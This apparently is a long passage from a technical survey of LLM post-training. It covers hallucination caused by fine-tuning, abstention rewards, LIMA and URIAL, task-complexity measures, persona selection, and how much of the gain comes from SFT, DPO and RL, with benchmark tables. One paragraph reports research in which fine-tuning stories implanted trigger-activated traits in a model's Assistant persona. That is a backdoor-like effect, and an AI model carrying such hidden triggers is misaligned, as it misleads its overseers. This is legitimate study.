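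Adding a small amount of known material near the end of training restored attention to the names and greatly reduced the hallucinations. Fine-tuning included none of the test facts, so this material could not have retaught them, and much of the knowledge that seemed lost must still have been in the model.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had predicted this problem in a 2023 talk about truthfulness. In his example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the fine-tuning data pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If the model learned the title in pretraining, this trains it to state what it has learned; otherwise, it trains the model to produce a film title without having learned one. The person writing the answer can't tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of what the model learned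 in pretraining.

Conversely, if a model knows the answer but is trained to say "I don't know", it learns to withhold information. Schulman expected both problems when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers. Goldberg (2023) develops the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, noting that the small model would learn to decline questions the larger one couldn't answer, even if the small model could answer some of them.

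Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers, so its feedback depends on what the model knows. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. With some invented numbers, say +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, a model whose chance of being right is p can expect this reward for answering:

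p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 75%. If wrong answers are not penalized, any guess is better than abstaining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such threshold. It pushes the model towards the example answer however likely the model already was to give it, and the push is stronger when the answer was unlikely.

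The scheme requires a model that can roughly estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. Schulman thought models could do this for simple questions. The model must also abstain sometimes at the start, since reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces. Schulman and Goldberg both propose using SFT to introduce phrases such as "I don't know", then using reinforcement learning to train the model when to use them. Goldberg warns that the model may learn to use them too often.

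Standard RLHF does not provide such a reward, as Schulman acknowledged. The reward model learns from rankings, which record which answer is better but not by how much. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently labelers choose one answer, which can differ greatly from how much harm the worse one would do. Yet the 75% threshold depends entirely on the sizes of the gaps. Labelers may also lack the information to check a claim, and then they reward what sounds right. Errors are even harder to catch in long answers, where one may sit among a hundred correct lines.

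One reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than its RLHF models, the opposite of what Schulman's argument predicts. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The measurement doesn't settle the matter, because it counted details the model added to a text supplied in the prompt, for example when summarizing it, and Schulman's argument is about facts the model must recall.

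Dang and colleagues trained all of the model's parameters, and the hallucinations still appeared. This is evidence against the other objection, that full fine-tuning would teach the model the new fact instead of teaching it to guess. The model may learn the fact about Han Solo and also learn to guess about other films.

Goldberg concludes that developers "must use RL" for questions about facts, which goes too far. Gekhman and colleagues taught a model to abstain with SFT alone. They took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". These are the results at the best stopping point, as shares of all test questions:

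| Answers given for unknown facts in training | Correct, % | Wrong, % | "I don't know", % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. When it answered, it was right 61.8% of the time, and this did not change after 50 passes through the data. The accuracy of the version trained on the true answers fell to 38.8% over the same number of passes.

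Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's hallucinated answers tend to resemble the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those responses are confident factual claims, the model also makes confident factual claims when asked about something unfamiliar. Changing the responses changes how it answers such questions.

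The effect on factual knowledge therefore depends on whether the training signal reflects what this particular model knows. In reinforcement learning it does, because the model is trained on its own sampled answers, provided right answers receive higher rewards than wrong ones. For SFT, someone has to measure the model's knowledge first, and Gekhman and colleagues sampled more than 15 million answers to do so. DPO's signal may or may not reflect the model's knowledge, depending on whether the preferred answers come from the model itself or from a stronger one that knows more. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to DPO when the pairs contain new facts, but they did not test this.

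## How little information turns a base model into an assistant

If post-training mainly brings out abilities that a base model already has, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made this argument from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, the model can already write many kinds of text, and it learns to write the kind that looks like a helpful answer.

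### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference data. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

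Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. LIMA also tended to beat LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

These percentages include ties, so the raters preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. Only the Alpaca comparison used the same base model. LIMA may have beaten text-davinci-003 because LLaMA was a better starting point, and there was no RLHF version of LLaMA 65B to compare it with. The experiment therefore shows that 1,000 careful examples can do more than 52,000 less careful ones, but not that they can replace RLHF. It also measured only which answers people liked, not whether the model had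 become better or worse at mathematics or recalling facts.

Other checks do support the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues rated LIMA's answers to 20 prompts unlike any in its training set, and judged nine excellent and four failures, about the same proportions as for familiar kinds of prompt. When they trained a smaller LLaMA model on Stack Exchange examples, using up to 16 times as many did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

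LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. Because 30 dialogues are so few, the base model could probably already write conversations. A small number of examples was less effective for safety. With 13 relevant examples in training, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a barking dog's food, it suggested a common antihistamine and began to give the dosage.

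### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did without training altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens in front of every request. The text describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's manner, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list and a short summary. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary instructions for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 risky ones. These are the average scores out of 5:

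| Base model | Simple question template | URIAL | Developer's own post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Sample answers in a plain style raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18, so most of URIAL's gain came from the ChatGPT-like style and the description of the assistant. A judge biased toward this style will give it higher scores whether or not the content is better. Lin and colleagues found that base models with URIAL remained weak at coding and mathematics, and they expected such tasks to still need training.

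They also examined which tokens post-training changes. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 1,000 prompts, and for each token it chose, they checked how the base model ranked that token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly ones like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone of an answer, organise it or begin a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts, and they differed most at the start of an answer.

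This test shows how a base model would continue an answer that a chat model has already begun well, but not that the base model would begin one well itself. The share of changed tokens also doesn't measure their importance. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) includes a chat model's solution to a problem about the price of pastries, which ends with the correct total of $694. At the first digit of the total, the base model's top choice was 8, which would have made the answer wrong. Nearly all the other differences in that solution are in wording.

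### Task complexity

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate had stalled because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", and they replace these terms with a single quantity.

A task, in their definition, has a set of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are problems, and an output scores 1 if it solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't. A program's score is its average over the inputs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ:

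C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it can also use the model

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The first quantity is the complexity of the task, and the last is the information the model contains about it. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If the program can use a model that can already do these things, it only has to supply what the model lacks.

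The reformulated hypothesis is that a short program that uses the model can reach a high score on many useful tasks that are complex without it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set thresholds for "short" and "high", but plot the best score they can find at each program length.

Task complexity extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No general method can compute either quantity. Researchers can only build programs and measure their lengths, and each length is an upper bound because a shorter program may exist.

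### Examples, weights and prompts as programs

Supporters of the hypothesis had pointed out that a few examples, a change to a few parameters or a good prompt can be enough to adapt a model. These look like separate arguments, but each method can become a Python script with a data file, and then their lengths are comparable:

- **Examples.** The file holds compressed training examples. The script decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and runs it on the test questions.
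- **Small weight changes.** The file holds an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the script attaches to the model. Each parameter takes 16 bits, or fewer if the program stores it less precisely.
- **Prompts.** The file holds a compressed prompt, which the script decompresses and puts in front of every question.

The compression uses the language model itself. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Text that the model already expects therefore takes few bits to store.

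The program's length excludes the model, the standard programming libraries and the work of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their mathematics adapters on 395,000 examples, but the length includes only the adapter and the script.

### How far short programs go

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B after the main stage of pretraining but before mid-training. On their own, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

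In most cases, prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, sets of examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. The script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, its examples took only about 650 bits, or 80 bytes. That isn't enough to teach arithmetic to a model that lacks it, so Olmo 3 32B must already have been able to solve most of these problems, and its low score without help mainly reflected poor elicitation.

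The researchers then compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The best program they found for the randomly initialised model solved 1.1% of the problems, and the best one for the pretrained model solved 67.6%. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score, and one of 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable rules such as writing only in lower case. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain on either test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to get it. Roughly, this means post-training makes the model do by default what it could already do.

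### Problems with the measurements

Upper bounds on program length are enough to show that little information suffices, because finding a shorter program would only mean that even less is needed. They are weaker evidence that the required length collapses after post-training, because a better search might find much shorter programs for the pretrained model and narrow the gap.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation for part of the collapse. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training material for the two main tests, GSM8K and IFEval. They added translation and a test of logical inference to separate out this effect. The comparison also spans mid-training, which for SmolLM3 used 3.2 trillion tokens, so some of what they credit to post-training may have happened during mid-training.

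Short programs don't reach the highest scores. With a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph from a standard image collection, Olmo 3 32B solved 78.4% of the mathematics problems, and much longer programs hardly improved on this. SmolLM3's best score, 58.4%, took a program of about 50 billion bits. That is roughly enough to store all three billion of the model's parameters at 16 bits each, so the program was in effect a retrained model. The post-trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, about 24 points more than the pretrained model did with any program. Either the pretrained model lacked some of the ability or nobody found the right program.

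Each program also adapts the model to only one task, whereas an assistant has to handle all the tasks and work out which one the user wants. Olmo 3's developers post-trained it on about 180 gigabytes of text. Much of that text may have been redundant, but a few short programs for separate tests can't show that a few kilobytes would have produced the same assistant.

### Objections to the hypothesis

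Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law. They used GPT-4o to classify the mistakes and found that formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall.

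They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%. LIMA's comparisons with other models could likewise have missed a large difference in ability.

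The improvement in reasoning doesn't have to be a new ability, because training can also make an existing skill more reliable. One of their own results gives some support for this. They wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The base model got 8% of the direct questions right, while a version fine-tuned on reasoning exercises, with no information about these events, got 32%. Since the exercises could not have taught the fine-tuned model the answers, it must have made better use of what it already knew or guessed better.

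Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes a target score because some tasks may require any amount of information to reach very high scores. This is fair, but it means they accept the finding. They now claim only that short programs reach high scores on many tasks, which is weaker than LIMA's suggestion that a small set of examples is sufficient.

Lambert argues that the hypothesis gets some intuitions right for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its win rate in chat comparisons, but the gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He therefore thinks Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. In his example, OLMoE Instruct's average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 between versions, mainly through better post-training. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 chassis: a good team can make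 the car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis.

This "elicitation theory" shares LIMA's premise that most of a model's potential comes from pretraining, but differs on how easily developers can bring that potential out. Lambert now expects his theory to hold only for lighter post-training, because developers are putting far more computation into reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and later runs have gone well beyond that.

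Vergara-Browne and colleagues give Lambert the same answer as Raghavendra and colleagues. They don't discuss the growth in computation, and their measure doesn't count computation. A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit per attempt, so a long reinforcement learning run can take in little information and still change a model a lot. In an extreme case, a short program containing the rules of chess and a routine for learning through self-play can learn to beat any human if it runs for long enough. A short program is therefore evidence that a model already had an ability only if the program itself does little training. The shortest programs for Olmo 3 are probably prompts, which would meet this condition.

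Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge by its location in the model. They froze all the layers of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model's predictions. The layer can learn to prefer other words, but it can't change how the model processes the text before it. Their results allow a comparison with LIMA's data and URIAL:

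| Test | Base, % | LIMA's data, % | URIAL, % | Last layer only, % | Chat model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 42 | 41 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 51 | 50 | 55 | 71 |
| Harmful responses, 7B | 66 | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The last layer alone eliminated harmful responses on this test, and on average it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial but reasoning requires deeper changes. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also accepts that much of the gap between base and chat models is stylistic, but argues that reasoning may be less a matter of style.

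Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can learn. When they trained only the last layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Prompting supports their point, because a prompt changes the processing in every layer without adding any ability to the model. What the last layer can't recover may therefore still be elicitation. However, the table is evidence against the idea that general assistant style is enough, since neither LIMA's data nor URIAL brought the 7-billion-parameter model close to the chat model's score in mathematics.

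### Selecting a format or selecting a character

According to LIMA, a few examples are enough because they show the model which format to use. Another explanation, called the persona selection model, is that they show it which character to portray. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic proposed it in 2026. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes it, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *R$^2$A* (2026) adds that the context of a conversation also shapes the character, which would explain how URIAL's description of an assistant works without training.

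Pretraining plausibly has this effect because it rewards better prediction, and a model that can infer the speaker's persona from the first lines of a text will predict the rest better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

Both explanations fit the short programs, because picking one option out of a million takes only about 20 bits, whether the options are formats or characters. Training that only selects a format should leave the model's opinions and values unchanged, whereas selecting a character would also bring in traits that the examples never showed.

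*Story Imprinting* reports such an effect after fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters, whose traits then appeared in the Assistant. In some stories, helpful and friendly characters talked about crows in response to a trigger. The stories contained no assistant answers to copy, so a change of format can't easily explain the result. The character account also better fits 1a3orn's model, which refused requests on Catholic grounds after training on Catholic opinions and unrelated refusals. But a ready-made character would hardly include a habit of talking about crows, so post-training can evidently add traits to the Assistant as well as select an existing character.

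Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training, and concluded that post-training elicits personas instead of installing them. Refusal doesn't always follow this pattern, since the base model's refusal direction barely affected Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotion equally well in the activations of base and instruction-tuned models, and interprets this as support for persona selection. The result fits the format account just as well, because pretraining builds such representations under both accounts.

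The phrase "selects and refines" also makes the persona selection model difficult to test. If refining can include any change at all, no experiment could provide evidence against it. Neither account readily explains why reasoning errors kept falling as Raghavendra and colleagues added examples, since the first hundred should have been enough to convey a format or a character.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a version in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so that no single character exists beforehand. The Assistant would then inherit whatever values those fragments carry, including some that its developers never intended. This is more of a concern when the training set is small, because a thousand examples can't cover every situation. In the situations they don't cover, the Assistant's behaviour would depend on speakers the developers did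 not choose.

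## How much of the gain comes from supervised data

A thousand examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant, but developers now use far more. Olmo 3 Think 32B trained on about 2.25 million example answers before any preference training or reinforcement learning. If most of a model's improvement appears at that stage, much of what people credit to RLHF comes from imitating example answers.

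### What each method selects from

SFT, filtered imitation and preference training all make some answers more likely at the expense of others, but they have different targets. In SFT, somebody supplies example answers. A model that learned them perfectly would give each kind of answer as often as it appears in the examples, regardless of how often it did so before SFT. If the base model could already write such answers, SFT only selects a behaviour learned in pretraining. But the examples may also contain methods that the model would almost never have used.

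Filtered imitation draws its examples from samples. In the simplest version, the model attempts each problem several times, software discards the wrong attempts, and the model trains on the rest. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p. A perfect learner would then give each correct answer y this probability, and wrong answers none:

new probability of y = π₀(y) / p

If preference training rewards correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, the optimum depends on β, the weight on the KL penalty. As β approaches zero, a model that originally solved a problem 10% of the time would approach solving it every time. Its KL divergence from the original model would approach 2.3 nats. With β at 0.5, it would solve the problem 45% of the time.

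In its original form, preference training shifts probability among the SFT model's own answers. Current practice is less strict about where the answers come from. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared the SFT model's answers with those of other models, and added pairs in which both answers came from other models.

### A ledger of the stages

One way to divide the credit is to test the model after each stage and compute

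SFT's share = (SFT score − base score) / (final score − base score)

The table does this for the two 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, using scores from Ettinger and colleagues. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, MATH consists of competition problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and AlpacaEval 2 measures win rate in chat. The final scores are for the 3.1 versions.

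| Model and test | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | SFT's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think: knowledge (MMLU) | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 89% |
| Think: mathematics (MATH) | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 99% |
| Think: instructions (IFEval) | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | at most 89% |
| Think: safety | – | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | at most 78% |
| Think: chat (AlpacaEval 2) | – | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 100% |
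| Instruct: knowledge (MMLU) | 76.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 60% |
| Instruct: mathematics (MATH) | 43.8 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 62% |
| Instruct: instructions (IFEval) | – | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | at most 99% |
| Instruct: safety | – | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | over 100% |
| Instruct: chat (AlpacaEval 2) | – | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | at most 71% |

For rows without a base score, we can still put a limit on SFT's share of the gain. If the final model beats the SFT model, the share is largest when the base score is zero, so it can't exceed the SFT score divided by the final score. If the final model scores lower than the SFT model, the share exceeds 100%, provided the base model scored lower than both.

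The Tülu 3 models of 2024 started from Meta's Llama 3.1. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version, with base scores from Ettinger and colleagues' later tests:

| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR | SFT's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 67.6 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | −283% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 19.2 | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 50% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.4 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 63% |
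| Instructions (IFEval) | – | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | at most 88% |
| Safety | – | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | over 100% |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | – | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | at most 36% |

SFT accounts for at least half of the gain in mathematics in all three models. DPO has its largest effect on chat ratings, which matches the InstructGPT comparisons. It nearly tripled Tülu 3 8B's win rate but also made the model somewhat less safe, a side effect that Lu and colleagues measured in small models.

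### Where the ratio misleads

The −283% is meaningless as a measure of what SFT did, because it divides a 1.7-point drop by an overall gain of only 0.6 points. The base figure is also an average of scores on four groups of subjects, under different test rules, and a slightly different average would have changed the share greatly.

Test rules also matter in the other rows. Ettinger and colleagues tested base models with one set of tests and finished models with another, which provides no worked examples but allows the model to write up to 32,768 tokens. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the 32-billion-parameter base model scores 77.6, and the Instruct model scores 69.0 after SFT and 84.0 at the end of training. SFT's share of the gain would be −134%. SFT is unlikely to have destroyed reasoning ability that DPO then restored in one stage, especially as the Think model scored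 88.8 after its SFT.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared models in a way that the base model's answer format can't affect. They turned the Llama base model and each saved Tülu 3 8B model into a reward model using the same preference data, then tested how often each reward model picked the better of two answers. The one built from the base model scored 72.9%, and the one built from the SFT model scored 84.2%. Starting from the DPO or RLVR models gave results 3% to 5% lower than starting from SFT. SFT had therefore changed more than the layout of answers. However, judging answers is a different skill from writing them, and the largest gains were on safety and difficult chat comparisons, not on reasoning.

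The Olmo 3 Instruct rows have a separate problem, because that model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint scored 66.2 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. After further SFT on short answers, the model scored 8.2, then 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. The later stages therefore account for almost 50 points in the ledger, although the Think SFT checkpoint had already scored higher than the final model. AIME scores rise with response length, so the later stages may mostly have let the model work at length again. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the earlier SFT on reasoning lowered the average on ten tests from 47.8 to 44.5, even though the finished answers contained no trace of that reasoning.

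Credit also depends on the order of the stages, because two of them can teach the same thing. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO before RLVR:

| Stages | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

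On AIME, DPO alone added 5.1 points and RLVR alone added 4.8, but together they added 6.6. Their gains overlap, and the overlap is counted toward whichever stage runs first. SFT always runs first in these recipes, which inflates its share of the gain wherever a later stage could have taught the same thing. These are single runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

A longer final stage reduces SFT's share even when the SFT itself is unchanged. The first release of Olmo 3 Think 32B had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and version 3.1 had 2,300. The upper limit on SFT's share fell from 94% to 78% for the safety score and from 78% to 54% for IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions. SFT's share is higher on IFEval, but Tülu 3's developers wrote SFT data based on the 25 kinds of constraint in that test, and both model families were trained on such constraints again in reinforcement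 learning, so IFBench is the better guide to instruction following in general.

The estimate also depends on where the baseline is set. Mid-training, which included worked problems, instructions and written-out reasoning, raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's MATH score from 26.7 to 46.9. That gain is counted here as part of the base model, but an estimate of what all supervised data contributes, not just the SFT stage, should probably include some of it.

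### The same answers, imitated or contrasted

Knowing that a score rose during DPO doesn't tell us why. The preferred answers may have been good examples to imitate, and then SFT on them would have done just as well. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. One copy of the model had more SFT on the preferred answers alone, while another had DPO on the pairs:

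| Test | Before | After more SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

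More SFT on the preferred answers lowered every score. DPO with the same preferred answers raised mathematics, code and logic scores, though it lowered MMLU slightly and IFEval by 4.5 points. The difference must have come from the weaker answers, the only data the SFT copy lacked. DPO models also solved more AIME problems than SFT models when given up to 32 attempts per problem, so DPO did more than make the usual answer more reliable.

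Imitation did harm even though Qwen 3 32B averages 83.2 on these tests and the student averaged 70.3. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the answers were weaker than those the student had already learned from. They had checked their SFT data more thoroughly, and for code and precise instructions they kept only answers that passed tests. They filtered the preferred DPO answers for topic and for mentions of the wrong developer, but apparently not for correctness. SFT on a subset of these answers checked for correctness might have done better.

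The DPO formula suggests why training on contrasting answers tolerates flaws in the preferred answer better than SFT does. Each update is proportional to the update that would make the preferred answer more likely minus the one that would make the rejected answer more likely. Features the two answers share, such as a Qwen model's habits of phrasing, should largely cancel, leaving the differences between a strong model's reasoning and a weak one's. SFT trains the model to reproduce everything in the preferred answer, including its mistakes and habits.

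The developers saw the same effect when they built preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct. Using a newer judge and better models to write the answers brought the average to 55.4, no improvement on the 55.5 from their older preference data, because the two answers in each pair now differed too little. Making sure that weak models wrote some of the answers raised the average to 56.3, always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4, and adding Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

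### What the difference has to consist of

Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the difference in quality between a preferred and a rejected answer can improve a model even when both answers are worse than its own. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B, which could already reason well. One set of pairs matched correct answers from DeepSeek-R1 with incorrect ones from the same model. In another, the preferred answers came from s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, two weaker models, and neither was checked for correctness. SFT on the preferred answers helped when they came from R1 and hurt when they came from s1-7B. DPO helped about equally in both cases.

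They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the preferred ones. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, barely changed, while scores in science and code rose steadily. A judge model also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each step in an answer followed from the last. The gap between preferred and rejected answers on this measure grew from 0.96 points with s1-7B as the stronger model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B.

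Training a model with DPO to prefer wrong answers to right ones can still improve its mathematics, so DPO's success does not seem to depend only on preferred answers being right more often. Lee and colleagues tried all four combinations of right and wrong answers on the same 3,500 problems, with both answers in each pair from Nemotron-4B. All four improved on the starting model's mathematics average of about 71.1%. Preferring right answers to wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and preferring one wrong answer to another gave the worst, 71.9%.

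Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. The results from the reversed pairs do not fit that conclusion well. A wrong answer from the same model usually contains worse reasoning than a right one, so training towards it should make the model worse. The correct attempts may have had other faults, or DPO on any such pairs may bring a small benefit unrelated to quality. The differences are also only about a point.

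Their practical advice is better supported. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in judged quality worked roughly as well as training on all 16,500, and scores on hard mathematics stayed within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. Choosing pairs by the gap in step-to-step coherence worked most consistently. But a random 5,000 might have worked nearly as well, because DPO often stops improving long before it has used all the data. In Olmo 3's experiments, chat and logic scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

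### Filtered imitation and reinforcement learning

Filtering a model's own answers for correctness and imitating them sounds like a supervised method, but its first step is nearly the same as that of RLVR. If p is the chance of solving a problem, then

gradient of p = p × average gradient of log π(y) over the model's correct answers

The left side is the average direction in which reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward changes the parameters. The average on the right is the direction in which imitating the correct answers changes them. For a single problem, the two differ only by the factor p, so reinforcement learning puts relatively less weight on problems the model rarely solves.

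Filtered imitation then keeps training on the old samples, whereas reinforcement learning draws new ones from the changed model. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts. For each problem, Olmo 3's algorithm takes a group of attempts and scores each one as its reward minus the group's average reward. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets 0.875, and each wrong attempt gets −0.125. Filtered imitation would use the one correct attempt and ignore the other seven. Neither method learns anything from a problem if every attempt fails. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts include a success only about 8% of the time.

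Repeating the filtering with fresh samples narrows the gap between filtered imitation and reinforcement learning, so a useful comparison would give both methods the same problems and the same number of samples. The published stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 don't allow this comparison, because their SFT answers come from other models and their reinforcement learning uses different prompts. The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to an equal-data test. SFT on R1's verified answers improved Nemotron-8B, and this is a form of filtered imitation, although the answers came from a teacher model. But the experiment compared SFT with DPO, not with reinforcement learning.

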